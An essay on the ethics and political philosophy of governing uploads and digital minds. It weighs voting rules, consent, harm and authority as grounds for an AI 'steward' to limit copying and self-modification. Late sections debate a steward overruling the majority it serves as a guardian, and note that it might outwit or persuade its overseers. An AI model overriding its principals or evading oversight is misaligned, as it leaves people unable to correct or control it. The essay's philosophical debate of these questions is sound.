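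Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They add that equal status need not mean equal treatment, and that a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody gains by making them. Lineage voting also leaves a loophole. If somebody builds a new mind that is not a copy of anyone, the steward has to decide whether it founds a lineage, and if it does, people can manufacture founders instead of copies.

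The lineage rule works much worse for food and shelter, or their digital equivalents, than for votes. A steward can split a vote a million ways without hurting anyone, but every human and every copy needs a minimum of resources to live. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. In that case, an equal income for everyone would eventually fall below what a human needs to live as digital minds multiplied. If the money went wherever it would do the most good, it would buy a digital mind a year of life before it bought a human a day. Dividing each founder's income among all of that founder's copies would protect the humans, but a million copies might be left without enough to run on.

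Another option is to give weight to what earlier people wanted. Many constitutions do this by requiring a large majority for any change. In the upload example, a two-thirds requirement would delay the end of protection by only five months, and a nine-tenths requirement by 16. A share of resources would remain effective for longer than a share of votes, because growth-maximisers could outvote a tenth of the electorate every time, but the owners of a tenth of the land would still have it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that present-day humanity might control about 10 percent of all accessible resources. They also think past generations might deserve more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation, because carrying out dead people's wishes arguably benefits them.

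But earlier people may have been badly wrong. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is meant to avoid such mistakes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act only where most of them would agree. Arbital compares this to bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice when there is none in the fridge, because the friend would have asked for lemonade if they had seen inside.

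Asking what people would want without competitive pressure would help the two lawyers who took the sleep drug, since both would choose shorter hours, but it would not change the answer of a growth-maximiser who wants to multiply for its own sake. The result therefore depends on whose wishes the steward starts from. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the humans who exist at the time. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that designers cannot leave this decision to the AI, and that excluding animals and conscious digital minds is unjustified in the same way as excluding women. Moret would include every being that can feel. This would protect conscious uploads from neglect, but if each one counted separately, people could again gain influence by copying themselves.

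Extrapolated wishes could be weighed by strength instead of counted like votes. Arbital gives an example in which a few people who care intensely about animals could prevail over a majority that cares only slightly about harming them. Leisure-takers might similarly keep a small reserve if growth-maximisers hardly missed it. But a pure growth-maximiser would care about every last resource, and people could build minds with very intense wishes to win. Shulman and Bostrom note that there is no natural scale for comparing the strength of different minds' preferences.

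A steward could instead protect people's interests regardless of their wishes. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Overriding wishes is easy to accept when it prevents misery but harder when it protects leisure, because theories disagree about what makes a life good. Some philosophers agree with Aristotle that a being flourishes when it fulfils its nature. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a digital mind's nature might come from the evolution that shaped it, in which case a growth-maximiser would presumably flourish by growing.

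Two cases show how much these rules differ. In one, the successors are contented workers who feel as much as people do but don't want leisure. In the other, they state the same wishes as those workers but feel nothing. In both, they make up 99.9 percent of the population, descend from one in every thousand founders, and want to stop protecting leisure.

| Rule | Contented workers | Successors that feel nothing |
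|---|---|---|
| Count present heads | They end the protection | They end it too, if they are allowed to vote |
| Count founding lineages | They have one vote in a thousand and lose | They lose, unless other lineages have also stopped feeling |
| Give weight to earlier wishes | Leisure stays protected, though almost nobody alive wants it | Conscious life stays protected, if earlier people asked for that |
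| Ask what informed people would want | Depends on whether the steward starts from the founders or the workers | Depends on whether wishes count without feelings |
| Protect interests | They go on working, with protection from misery and perhaps a right to rest | They have no claims, if interests require experience |

### Workers who never wanted a holiday

The contented workers may seem to have adaptive preferences, meaning they want only what their circumstances shaped them to want. The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected to the conclusion that the fox loses nothing by going without them. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural India who had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme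 reached them, they began to demand clean water and visits from a health worker.

In both examples, better circumstances would bring out a wish that worse ones had suppressed. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably eat the grapes. But a growth-maximiser would turn down a holiday even if taking it meant losing no income or rank, because it has no suppressed wish for one. Its founder may have loved work above everything else long before anyone could upload, and selection made such people common without changing any of them.

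The idea fits better if somebody altered the workers. In Shulman's breeding programme, an experimenter might start with an upload who loved music and end with a copy that did not. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers who build a mind from nothing must choose its preferences, because they have no default design to depart from. An altered upload has a default because it began as a copy of a particular person. As in Bostrom's safety pacts, a steward could wake a saved copy of the music lover and ask what it thought of the change.

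A genuine preference can also lead to exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not protect minds as capable as a human adult's if an unusually compliant one can copy itself into an enormous underclass. One person in a billion who really doesn't mind terrible pay could then set the wage for everyone. However sincere that person is, other workers would have to accept the same terms or lose their jobs.

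Nussbaum's remedy is to guarantee everyone certain opportunities, whether or not they ask for them. Her list includes play, and she notes that someone with opportunities for play can still choose to be a workaholic. A steward could similarly give every upload a right to time off and let the contented workers ignore it. This would help anyone whose taste for leisure was only suppressed. But employers would prefer to copy workers who never used the right, so people who wanted leisure would still become rare.

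The contented workers could hardly complain about selection themselves, because of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he discussed a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so the first child cannot say that waiting would have been better for it if its life is worth living. Similarly, without selection the contented workers would not exist, and other people might have existed in their place.

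The same excuse applies to protecting leisure. People created under a tax on growth-maximisers would owe their existence to the tax, and the growth-maximisers who were never created could not object. Only people who exist either way can be made worse off. Uploads need not age, so some of the original leisure-takers might still be alive after 100 months, and they could truthfully say that they had lost the society they wanted because of selection.

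The argument also depends on who counts as the same person. Parents who choose a different embryo get a different child, but parents who edit an embryo arguably change the life of a child they would have had anyway. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If the copy is the same person, an upload bred to stop loving music could complain that the breeding made it worse off.

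Some philosophers think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists, or who would exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would leave us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to accept. Parfit thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. But protecting leisure would make the upload population far smaller, so a steward would have to compare a few good lives with a great many lives that are more limited. Parfit looked for a satisfactory way to make such comparisons and did not find one.

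### Successors that feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a being without feelings could still have claims on others. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what makes life worthwhile) as a full member of society. They argue that an AI could have both without feeling anything, though they do not think any current system does.

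They ask what would happen if engineers gave such an AI about as much capacity to feel as a shrimp has. If feeling were required for citizenship, this small change would turn something with the standing of a chair into a full citizen. Requiring more feeling than that might leave a human who got unusually little pleasure or pain from life with fewer rights than other people. They also think it would be insulting to test prospective citizens for feelings, even if almost every human would pass. And they argue that it would be hypocritical to demand proof of feelings from an AI, because people cannot prove their own to everyone's satisfaction.

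These are good reasons not to rank citizens by how much they feel, but it may still matter whether anyone feels at all. Bostrom's uninhabited society could be full of fair and cooperative successors, and still nobody would enjoy living in it. A steward might give such successors legal rights but refuse to let them replace everyone who feels. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not extend human rights to them unchanged, because they doubt that people and artificial persons would be equal enough in power, or need each other enough, to have the usual reasons to cooperate.

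A steward would probably not know whether its successors were conscious. If it thought each had a one-in-ten chance of being conscious, it could give each a tenth of a vote, but in the upload example this would delay their majority by only about 17 months. The lineage rule would protect conscious beings for longer, provided some lineages stayed conscious. If every lineage gradually outsourced its mind, as in Bostrom's scenario, all the votes would pass to successors that felt nothing, and conscious life would be protected only by whatever safeguards earlier people had set up.

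Rawls's test might exclude many growth-maximisers, whether or not they had feelings. It requires a sense of justice, which means acting from fair principles and not just complying with them, so an agent that kept its promises only when this helped it multiply would fail. Rawls also thought that people must be able to revise their idea of a good life. Selection favours lineages whose values never drift, and some of their members might be unable to do this. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that philosophers have a long record of denying that various groups of people were rational enough for full rights. A steward could too easily use the test to disqualify whoever was about to outvote the people it preferred.

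## On what authority could a steward limit copying and self-modification?

Knowing whose wishes to follow would not give a steward the right to enforce them. A doctor who is certain that a patient would be better off without cigarettes still has no right to take them away. Similarly, a tax on growth-maximisers might be good for the world even if nobody had the right to impose it.

A right to impose a rule also does not always create a duty to obey it. An army may hold the enemy soldiers it captures, yet most people think a prisoner who tries to escape does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a ruler might be justified in issuing and enforcing orders that nobody has a duty to follow. According to the same encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy*, however, John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein think citizens' obligations to a state depend on whether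 its use of force is justified.

A steward that controlled all the hardware could stop people from copying themselves whether or not they accepted the rule. But a register of copies relies on honest reporting, so it would work much better if people believed they ought to comply.

### Rules that people agree to

People can give an authority the right to restrain them. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but costs the group 2 units through overgrazing, shared equally. The owner gains 0.8 overall, but if all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin's remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". One of his examples is taxes, which nobody enjoys but people accept because voluntary taxes would reward those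 without a conscience.

Hardin thought that asking people to have fewer children would fail, because those who agreed would end up outnumbered, as leisure-takers do. He concluded that societies had to give up the freedom to have as many children as one likes. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, largely without coercion, so he seems to have been wrong about people, at least so far. His argument fits uploads better, because they could double in number every month.

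Agreement is a good basis for restraining the two lawyers who took the sleep drug, since both would vote for an eight-hour limit. It is also a good basis for restraining space colonists who hurry only because they fear their rivals. But growth-maximisers don't want the race to end. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin replies to such objections that no society waits for unanimous agreement before making a reform, and that nobody regrets limiting bank robbers' freedom. That is true, but stopping a bank robber is justified because the money belongs to somebody else, not because most people voted for the law. A majority can also change. In the two-type example, growth-maximisers could use Hardin's principle to abolish the limits soon after month 50.

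A steward might argue that growth-maximisers accept its rules by living under its protection. David Hume rejected this kind of argument with the example of a man carried onto a ship against his will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea, so staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. An upload would likewise have nowhere else to go if the steward governed everywhere.

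If a steward gave uploads a week to object to a copying limit, their silence would count as consent only if the steward already had some authority. When the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. But Lea Brilmayer, a legal scholar, points out that they would not have agreed if a window washer had swung in and made the same proposal.

Growth-maximisers might still owe something in return for benefits they never asked for. Christopher Wellman argues that people who benefit from a peaceful society should do their fair share to maintain it, which means obeying its laws. Robert Nozick's objection was that someone who merely hears neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker doesn't owe them a day's work. The usual reply is that peace, unlike the loudspeaker, is essential to a decent life. By that standard, growth-maximisers should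 help pay for the steward's courts and police. Protecting other people's leisure does nothing for growth-maximisers, so it is much more like the loudspeaker.

### Terms accepted before copying

Explicit terms would avoid these difficulties. A person could promise before being scanned to make no more than ten copies, and each copy would remember making that promise. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what they did last year.

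There are limits to what such a promise could cover. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the reason for respecting people's choices is to protect their freedom, and this choice would end it. He also thought people should have some way to back out of nearly any contract that isn't about money. A limit on copies leaves an upload free to do almost everything else, so it seems fair to enforce. A promise never to change one's own values would be much harder to defend.

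People might also sign because the alternative was death. That alone wouldn't make the promise worthless, because soldiers who surrender to save their lives are still expected to keep their word. But the promise would mean much less if the steward had blocked every other way to upload. And the terms could not bind anyone who never accepted them, such as a mind built from scratch or a child whose parents edited its genes.

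### Copying that harms other people

Mill thought that society may restrict a person's freedom in order to protect others, but not merely for that person's own good. In *On Liberty*, he applied this principle to having children. Some European countries forbade couples to marry unless they could show that they had the means to support a family. Mill wrote that such laws did not violate liberty, whether or not they were wise. He considered it a crime against a child to create it without a reasonable chance of a good life. He also thought that in an overcrowded country, having more than a very few children was an offence against everyone who lived by their labour, because the extra workers would lower wages.

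Hanson's contract lawyer would harm other lawyers if she copied herself until they were out of work. But Mill also accepted that people may harm their competitors by fair means. The law does not protect applicants in a crowded profession from losing a job to someone else. It is hard to see why a lawyer may take another's clients by working harder but not by making a copy, particularly since the clients benefit from lower fees either way. Perhaps the difference is scale, since a million copies could leave no other lawyer able to earn a living, which one successful lawyer would not do.

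The case for restriction is clearer when copies draw on public money. Suppose a fund divides 1,000 units a year equally among 1,000 uploads. If one of them makes 999 copies, each of the 1,999 uploads gets about half a unit, and the other 999 original uploads lose about half their income. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a guaranteed income would therefore require limits on digital reproduction in the short run, whereas the problem would take far longer to appear among biological people. A rule that parents must provide for their copies in advance would closely resemble the marriage laws that Mill defended.

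A lineage that paid for all its own copies and expanded only into empty space would not be harming anybody in this way, but it might become dangerous later. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to the resources of space could grow until its neighbours were powerless, and could then coerce them easily. A steward would therefore have reason to watch such a lineage, and perhaps to limit its weapons or the territory it can claim. But governments can justify almost anything by pointing to possible future harm, so a steward would need evidence of a real threat and not just a high growth rate.

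### Following someone who knows better

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify someone in subjecting their will to another person's. He answers that people should follow an authority, whether or not they have consented to it, if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club that bans inflatable slides from its marina. A member who wants the marina to run well may do better to follow the board's rules than to decide each case for herself.

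Raz adds that getting the right result must matter more than deciding for oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could choose better friends for a man than he would, though it would still be better for him to choose his own.

Raz's theory gives some support to limits on self-modification. Suppose an upload who loves music is considering a planning module, and the steward knows that 300 of the last 1,000 buyers lost interest in music within a year. The upload would do well to listen to the steward, especially since it might not want to change back afterwards. But the theory gives the steward much less reason to stop someone who knows the odds and still wants the module, because deciding what kind of person to become seems at least as personal as choosing one's friends.

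The theory is even harder to apply to growth-maximisers, whose goals give them no reason to pay a tax that slows them down. Raz thought that people have some duties regardless of what they want. If everyone has a duty to keep leisure in the world, growth-maximisers have it too, and the steward could help them fulfil it. But this assumes that protecting leisure is valuable enough to create such a duty, which a growth-maximiser would deny.

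Giving good advice may also not be enough to give someone authority. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a client who would earn more by always following her financial adviser's instructions. The client doesn't have to answer to the adviser if she ignores the instructions, and the adviser may not sell her shares without permission. Raz replied that he was explaining when people have a duty to obey, which is separate from whether the authority has a right to their obedience. So even where Raz's argument works, it may show only that uploads ought to follow the steward, not that the steward may force them to.

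Placani also doubts that people could know when an authority meets Raz's conditions. They may have good reason to go along with it without being able to tell whether it is legitimate, and there may be no common scale for comparing a better result with the value of deciding for oneself. These problems would be worse with a steward far more intelligent than the people it governed. If it published its predictions, people could check whether it was right about who would lose interest in music, but they couldn't use that record to tell whether losing that interest was bad.

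### Acting for people who do not exist yet

Mill complained that people treated children as if they were literally part of their father. He thought the state had a duty to closely supervise any power it allowed one person to have over another. Somebody who makes a copy or edits an embryo has great power over the result, so a steward might act as a trustee for minds that cannot yet speak for themselves.

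Bostrom and Shulman propose several rules of this kind. Firms and governments that create digital minds may lack the sympathy that parents normally feel, so the law should prevent them from creating minds that would not have good enough lives. Digital minds might need something like the services that protect children from abuse, and nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment. Some rules might even have to apply to an AI's private thoughts, because a powerful AI could create conscious beings in its imagination and mistreat them there.

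A steward acting as a trustee can insist that new minds have good lives, but this duty gives it little reason to prefer one kind of contented mind to another. A growth-maximiser's copies might enjoy their work and be glad to exist. Since a tax or quota changes who will exist, the steward could not claim to protect those copies by preventing their existence.

### Value that nobody wants

A steward could instead claim to protect something that would be valuable even if nobody wanted it. Many people think it would be wrong for the last person on Earth to destroy every forest and kill every animal before dying, although nobody would be left to miss them. If conscious experience is valuable in the same way, a steward would have a reason to preserve it even if every remaining agent were indifferent to it.

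Some philosophers hold that certain goals are urgent enough to justify a state's authority without anybody's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists peace, basic justice and democratic government among the candidates. Preventing the permanent end of conscious life might belong on that list, but preserving holidays among contented workers is a much less plausible candidate.

A. John Simmons objects that a state would not be entitled to annex its neighbour even if it governed well and served an important goal. Anna Stilz agrees that good government is not enough, and thinks political institutions must reflect the judgments and priorities of the people who live under them. She would allow a state to override people who reject basic justice. But a growth-maximiser that kept its contracts and respected other people's property would not be rejecting justice merely because it had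 no interest in leisure.

The argument from value is therefore strongest for measures that take the least from people. A steward could set aside a small part of the unclaimed universe for conscious life without interfering with anyone's mind or seizing their property. This would still deny that territory to people who might have wanted it, but their complaint would be weak if plenty remained.

| Ground | Measures it supports | Whom it fails to bind |
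|---|---|---|
| Agreement to shared restraint | Equal limits on copying, working hours or races for territory | Growth-maximisers who never wanted the race to end |
| Terms accepted before copying | A maximum number of copies, registration, money set aside for each copy | Anyone who never accepted the terms |
| Harm to others | Limits on copying that ruins other people's livelihoods or drains public funds | Lineages that pay their own way and threaten nobody |
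| Better judgment | Warnings and waiting periods before risky changes to one's own mind | People who understand the risks, or whose goals the measures do not serve |
| Trusteeship for future minds | Minimum standards for new minds, inspections, bans on creating misery | People who change only themselves, or whose copies would have good lives |
| Value that nobody needs to want | A small reserve for conscious life | People who reasonably deny that it has this value |

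No single ground here justifies every measure, and a steward could not simply combine them to do so. Most of them do not apply to a growth-maximiser that never agreed to anything, supports its own contented copies and threatens nobody.

### Is there a right to make copies?

Many people regard the freedom to have children as a basic right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) gives two main reasons for it, which are people's right to control their own bodies and their strong interest in creating and raising a child. The right to control one's body explains why forced sterilisation and forced abortion are such serious wrongs, and it protects enhanced humans as fully as anyone else. It applies much less to uploads, since a steward could refuse to run another copy without touching the original.

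Uploads could also have an interest in bringing up a child, but perhaps that interest would not extend to making a million copies. Sarah Conly argues that one child is enough to satisfy it, so governments may sometimes limit family size if overpopulation would seriously harm others. *On the Human Right to Found a Family* defends a right to have several children, and argues that the case for limits often misjudges the value of the relationship between parents and children. This is a good defence of large families, but it gives little support to an upload that copies itself to fill a thousand jobs, because the copies begin as adults and nobody brings them up. A growth-maximiser might mind a limit more than most people would mind being childless, but wanting something strongly does not by itself create a right to it.

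Bostrom and Shulman conclude that reproductive freedom would need "adaptation" for AIs whose capacity to reproduce far exceeds ours. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which restrict how billionaires can spend money to influence elections, even though billionaires have the same right to free speech as everyone else. They also suggest that people should prefer to create minds whose wishes don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. Growth-maximisers would do badly by that standard. The comparison with billionaires supports a limit on very large numbers of copies, but it gives no reason to forbid an upload from making a single copy.

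The history of compulsory sterilisation is a strong reason for caution. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), a man with one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery challenged a law that would have sterilised him as a habitual criminal. The law exempted embezzlers, so a clerk who repeatedly took more than $20 from his employer's till could not be sterilised, though a stranger who repeatedly stole the same amount could. The court struck the law down. It called having children a basic civil right and warned that, in the wrong hands, a power to sterilise could cause groups the majority disliked to disappear.

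A steward that resisted selection would be trying to make one type of person rarer, which is very close to what the court feared. Taxes and permits are far less cruel than surgery, but they could still be unjust if they singled out a group. A limit of ten copies for everyone would be easier to defend than a tax on growth-maximisers alone, even though the limit would restrict growth-maximisers most.

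### Would control amount to slavery?

Hanson points out that people try to influence their children but accept that each generation will change its culture when it grows up. Yet many of the same people are horrified at the thought of giving digital minds that freedom. They want such minds to keep serving biological humans and following human customs, which looks to Hanson a lot like slavery.

There is a strong case against forcing digital minds to work or forbidding them to form their own cultures. Bostrom and Shulman agree that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can give that consent. But limiting copying is different from slavery. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. These were terrible abuses, but the people who lived under the policy were not slaves. An upload limited to ten copies could still choose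 its work, keep its wages and change its religion.

The charge would become more serious if a steward combined several measures. Growth-maximisers might have to pay a tax that funds other people's leisure, have almost no votes to oppose it, and be unable to leave. Each measure might be defensible alone, but together they would create a class of people who worked partly for others and had almost no say in it.

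Even a kind steward might be a master. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit argue that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. An upload that needed permission to modify its own mind would be in a similar position, even if the steward always granted it. The steward's competence would not help either. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that giving a government unnecessary power does more harm the more efficient the government is, and a steward might be the most efficient government that ever existed.

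The usual answer is to replace a ruler's discretion with public rules that bind the ruler too. *The Tragedy of the Commons* recalls the old question of who will watch the watchers, and calls for institutions that keep officials honest. Bostrom and Shulman would put AI police and military forces under the joint control of several groups. Such oversight might fail if the steward could outwit or persuade its overseers. But doing without a steward wouldn't guarantee freedom, because a lineage that outgrew all the others could dominate them without any public rules.

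### Can a servant overrule the people it serves?

A steward that exists to carry out people's wishes seems to have no authority to forbid what they want. It could refuse to help without claiming any authority, as a builder can turn down a job. But if the steward ran all the computers, refusing to help someone make a copy would amount to forbidding it.

The steward might reply that it is following the instructions of those who set it up, as trustees often do. If a grandmother leaves money for her grandchildren's education, the trustee can refuse to spend it on a sports car. In English law, adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything in a trust can usually agree to end it, but not while there may be more beneficiaries yet to be born. A steward acting for all future generations would always have unborn beneficiaries, so on this model nobody could dismiss it. That is a good reason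 to give it a narrow task or a fixed term, after which its powers would lapse unless the living renewed them.

A steward whose mandate had to be renewed by equal vote could not protect leisure for long if growth-maximisers became the majority. It would then have to stop protecting leisure or overrule the majority as a guardian. Guardianship can sometimes be justified, but the steward would need a justification other than the wishes of the people it overruled.

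### Which safeguards would help?

The most direct answer to the objection about reproductive freedom is for the steward to use the least restrictive measure that works. If sharing votes among copies and requiring money for each new one would solve the problem, the steward should not also limit copying. Hardin made a similar point about parking meters, which discourage drivers from staying too long without forbidding it. But the steward would be no less of a master under this rule, since it would still decide which measures were necessary.

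Independent review would protect people from a steward's mistakes. Suppose a steward tests a million uploads for growth-maximising motives, one in a thousand has them, and the test is right 99 percent of the time. The steward will identify 990 growth-maximisers and wrongly accuse 9,990 others, so about 91 percent of those accused will be innocent. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, Chief Justice Stone objected that a prisoner facing sterilization had no chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. Uploads should have a similar chance to contest a test result. Regulating how many copies people make would be better still, because nobody would have to guess at their motives.

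But a bad law is still bad when it is applied after a fair hearing. Stone accepted that a state could sterilise people after a proper inquiry, and cited *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision that upheld Virginia's sterilisation of people the state called "feeble-minded". Reviewers would therefore need the power to reject a rule as well as to correct how the steward applies it. They would also need advice from AI systems that the steward did not control, or they would have to rely on the steward for most of the facts.

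The court was also concerned that a sterilised person could never recover what they had lost. Reversible limits avoid this problem, since a steward can refuse a permit this year and grant it the next. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the wish to reverse them. Bostrom's safety pacts would also make many changes to one's own mind reversible, but they would give a person's past self considerable power over their present self.

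Lost growth is harder to restore. If a lineage could double every month and the steward wrongly stopped it for ten months, the lineage would be about a thousandth of the size it would otherwise have reached. Lifting the ban would not close this gap, so the steward would also have to let the lineage make the missing copies or compensate it in some other way.

A right to leave would be the best answer to the charge of slavery. It would also make staying better evidence of consent, because people could leave safely, unlike the man on Hume's ship. But growth-maximisers who left could multiply without limit and eventually overwhelm the society they came from. The steward could let them live by their own customs in their own territory while keeping a common limit on copying, though that limit is the rule they most wanted to escape.

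So a steward might still have to restrain a growth-maximiser that had harmed nobody and never agreed to its rules. If this can be justified, the growth-maximiser would be more like a captured soldier than a criminal, in that the steward could stop it from multiplying but should not punish it for trying, and might owe it something in return. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs with dangerous goals may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. If compensating them at the time is too risky, society could save copies of them to compensate once the danger has passed.
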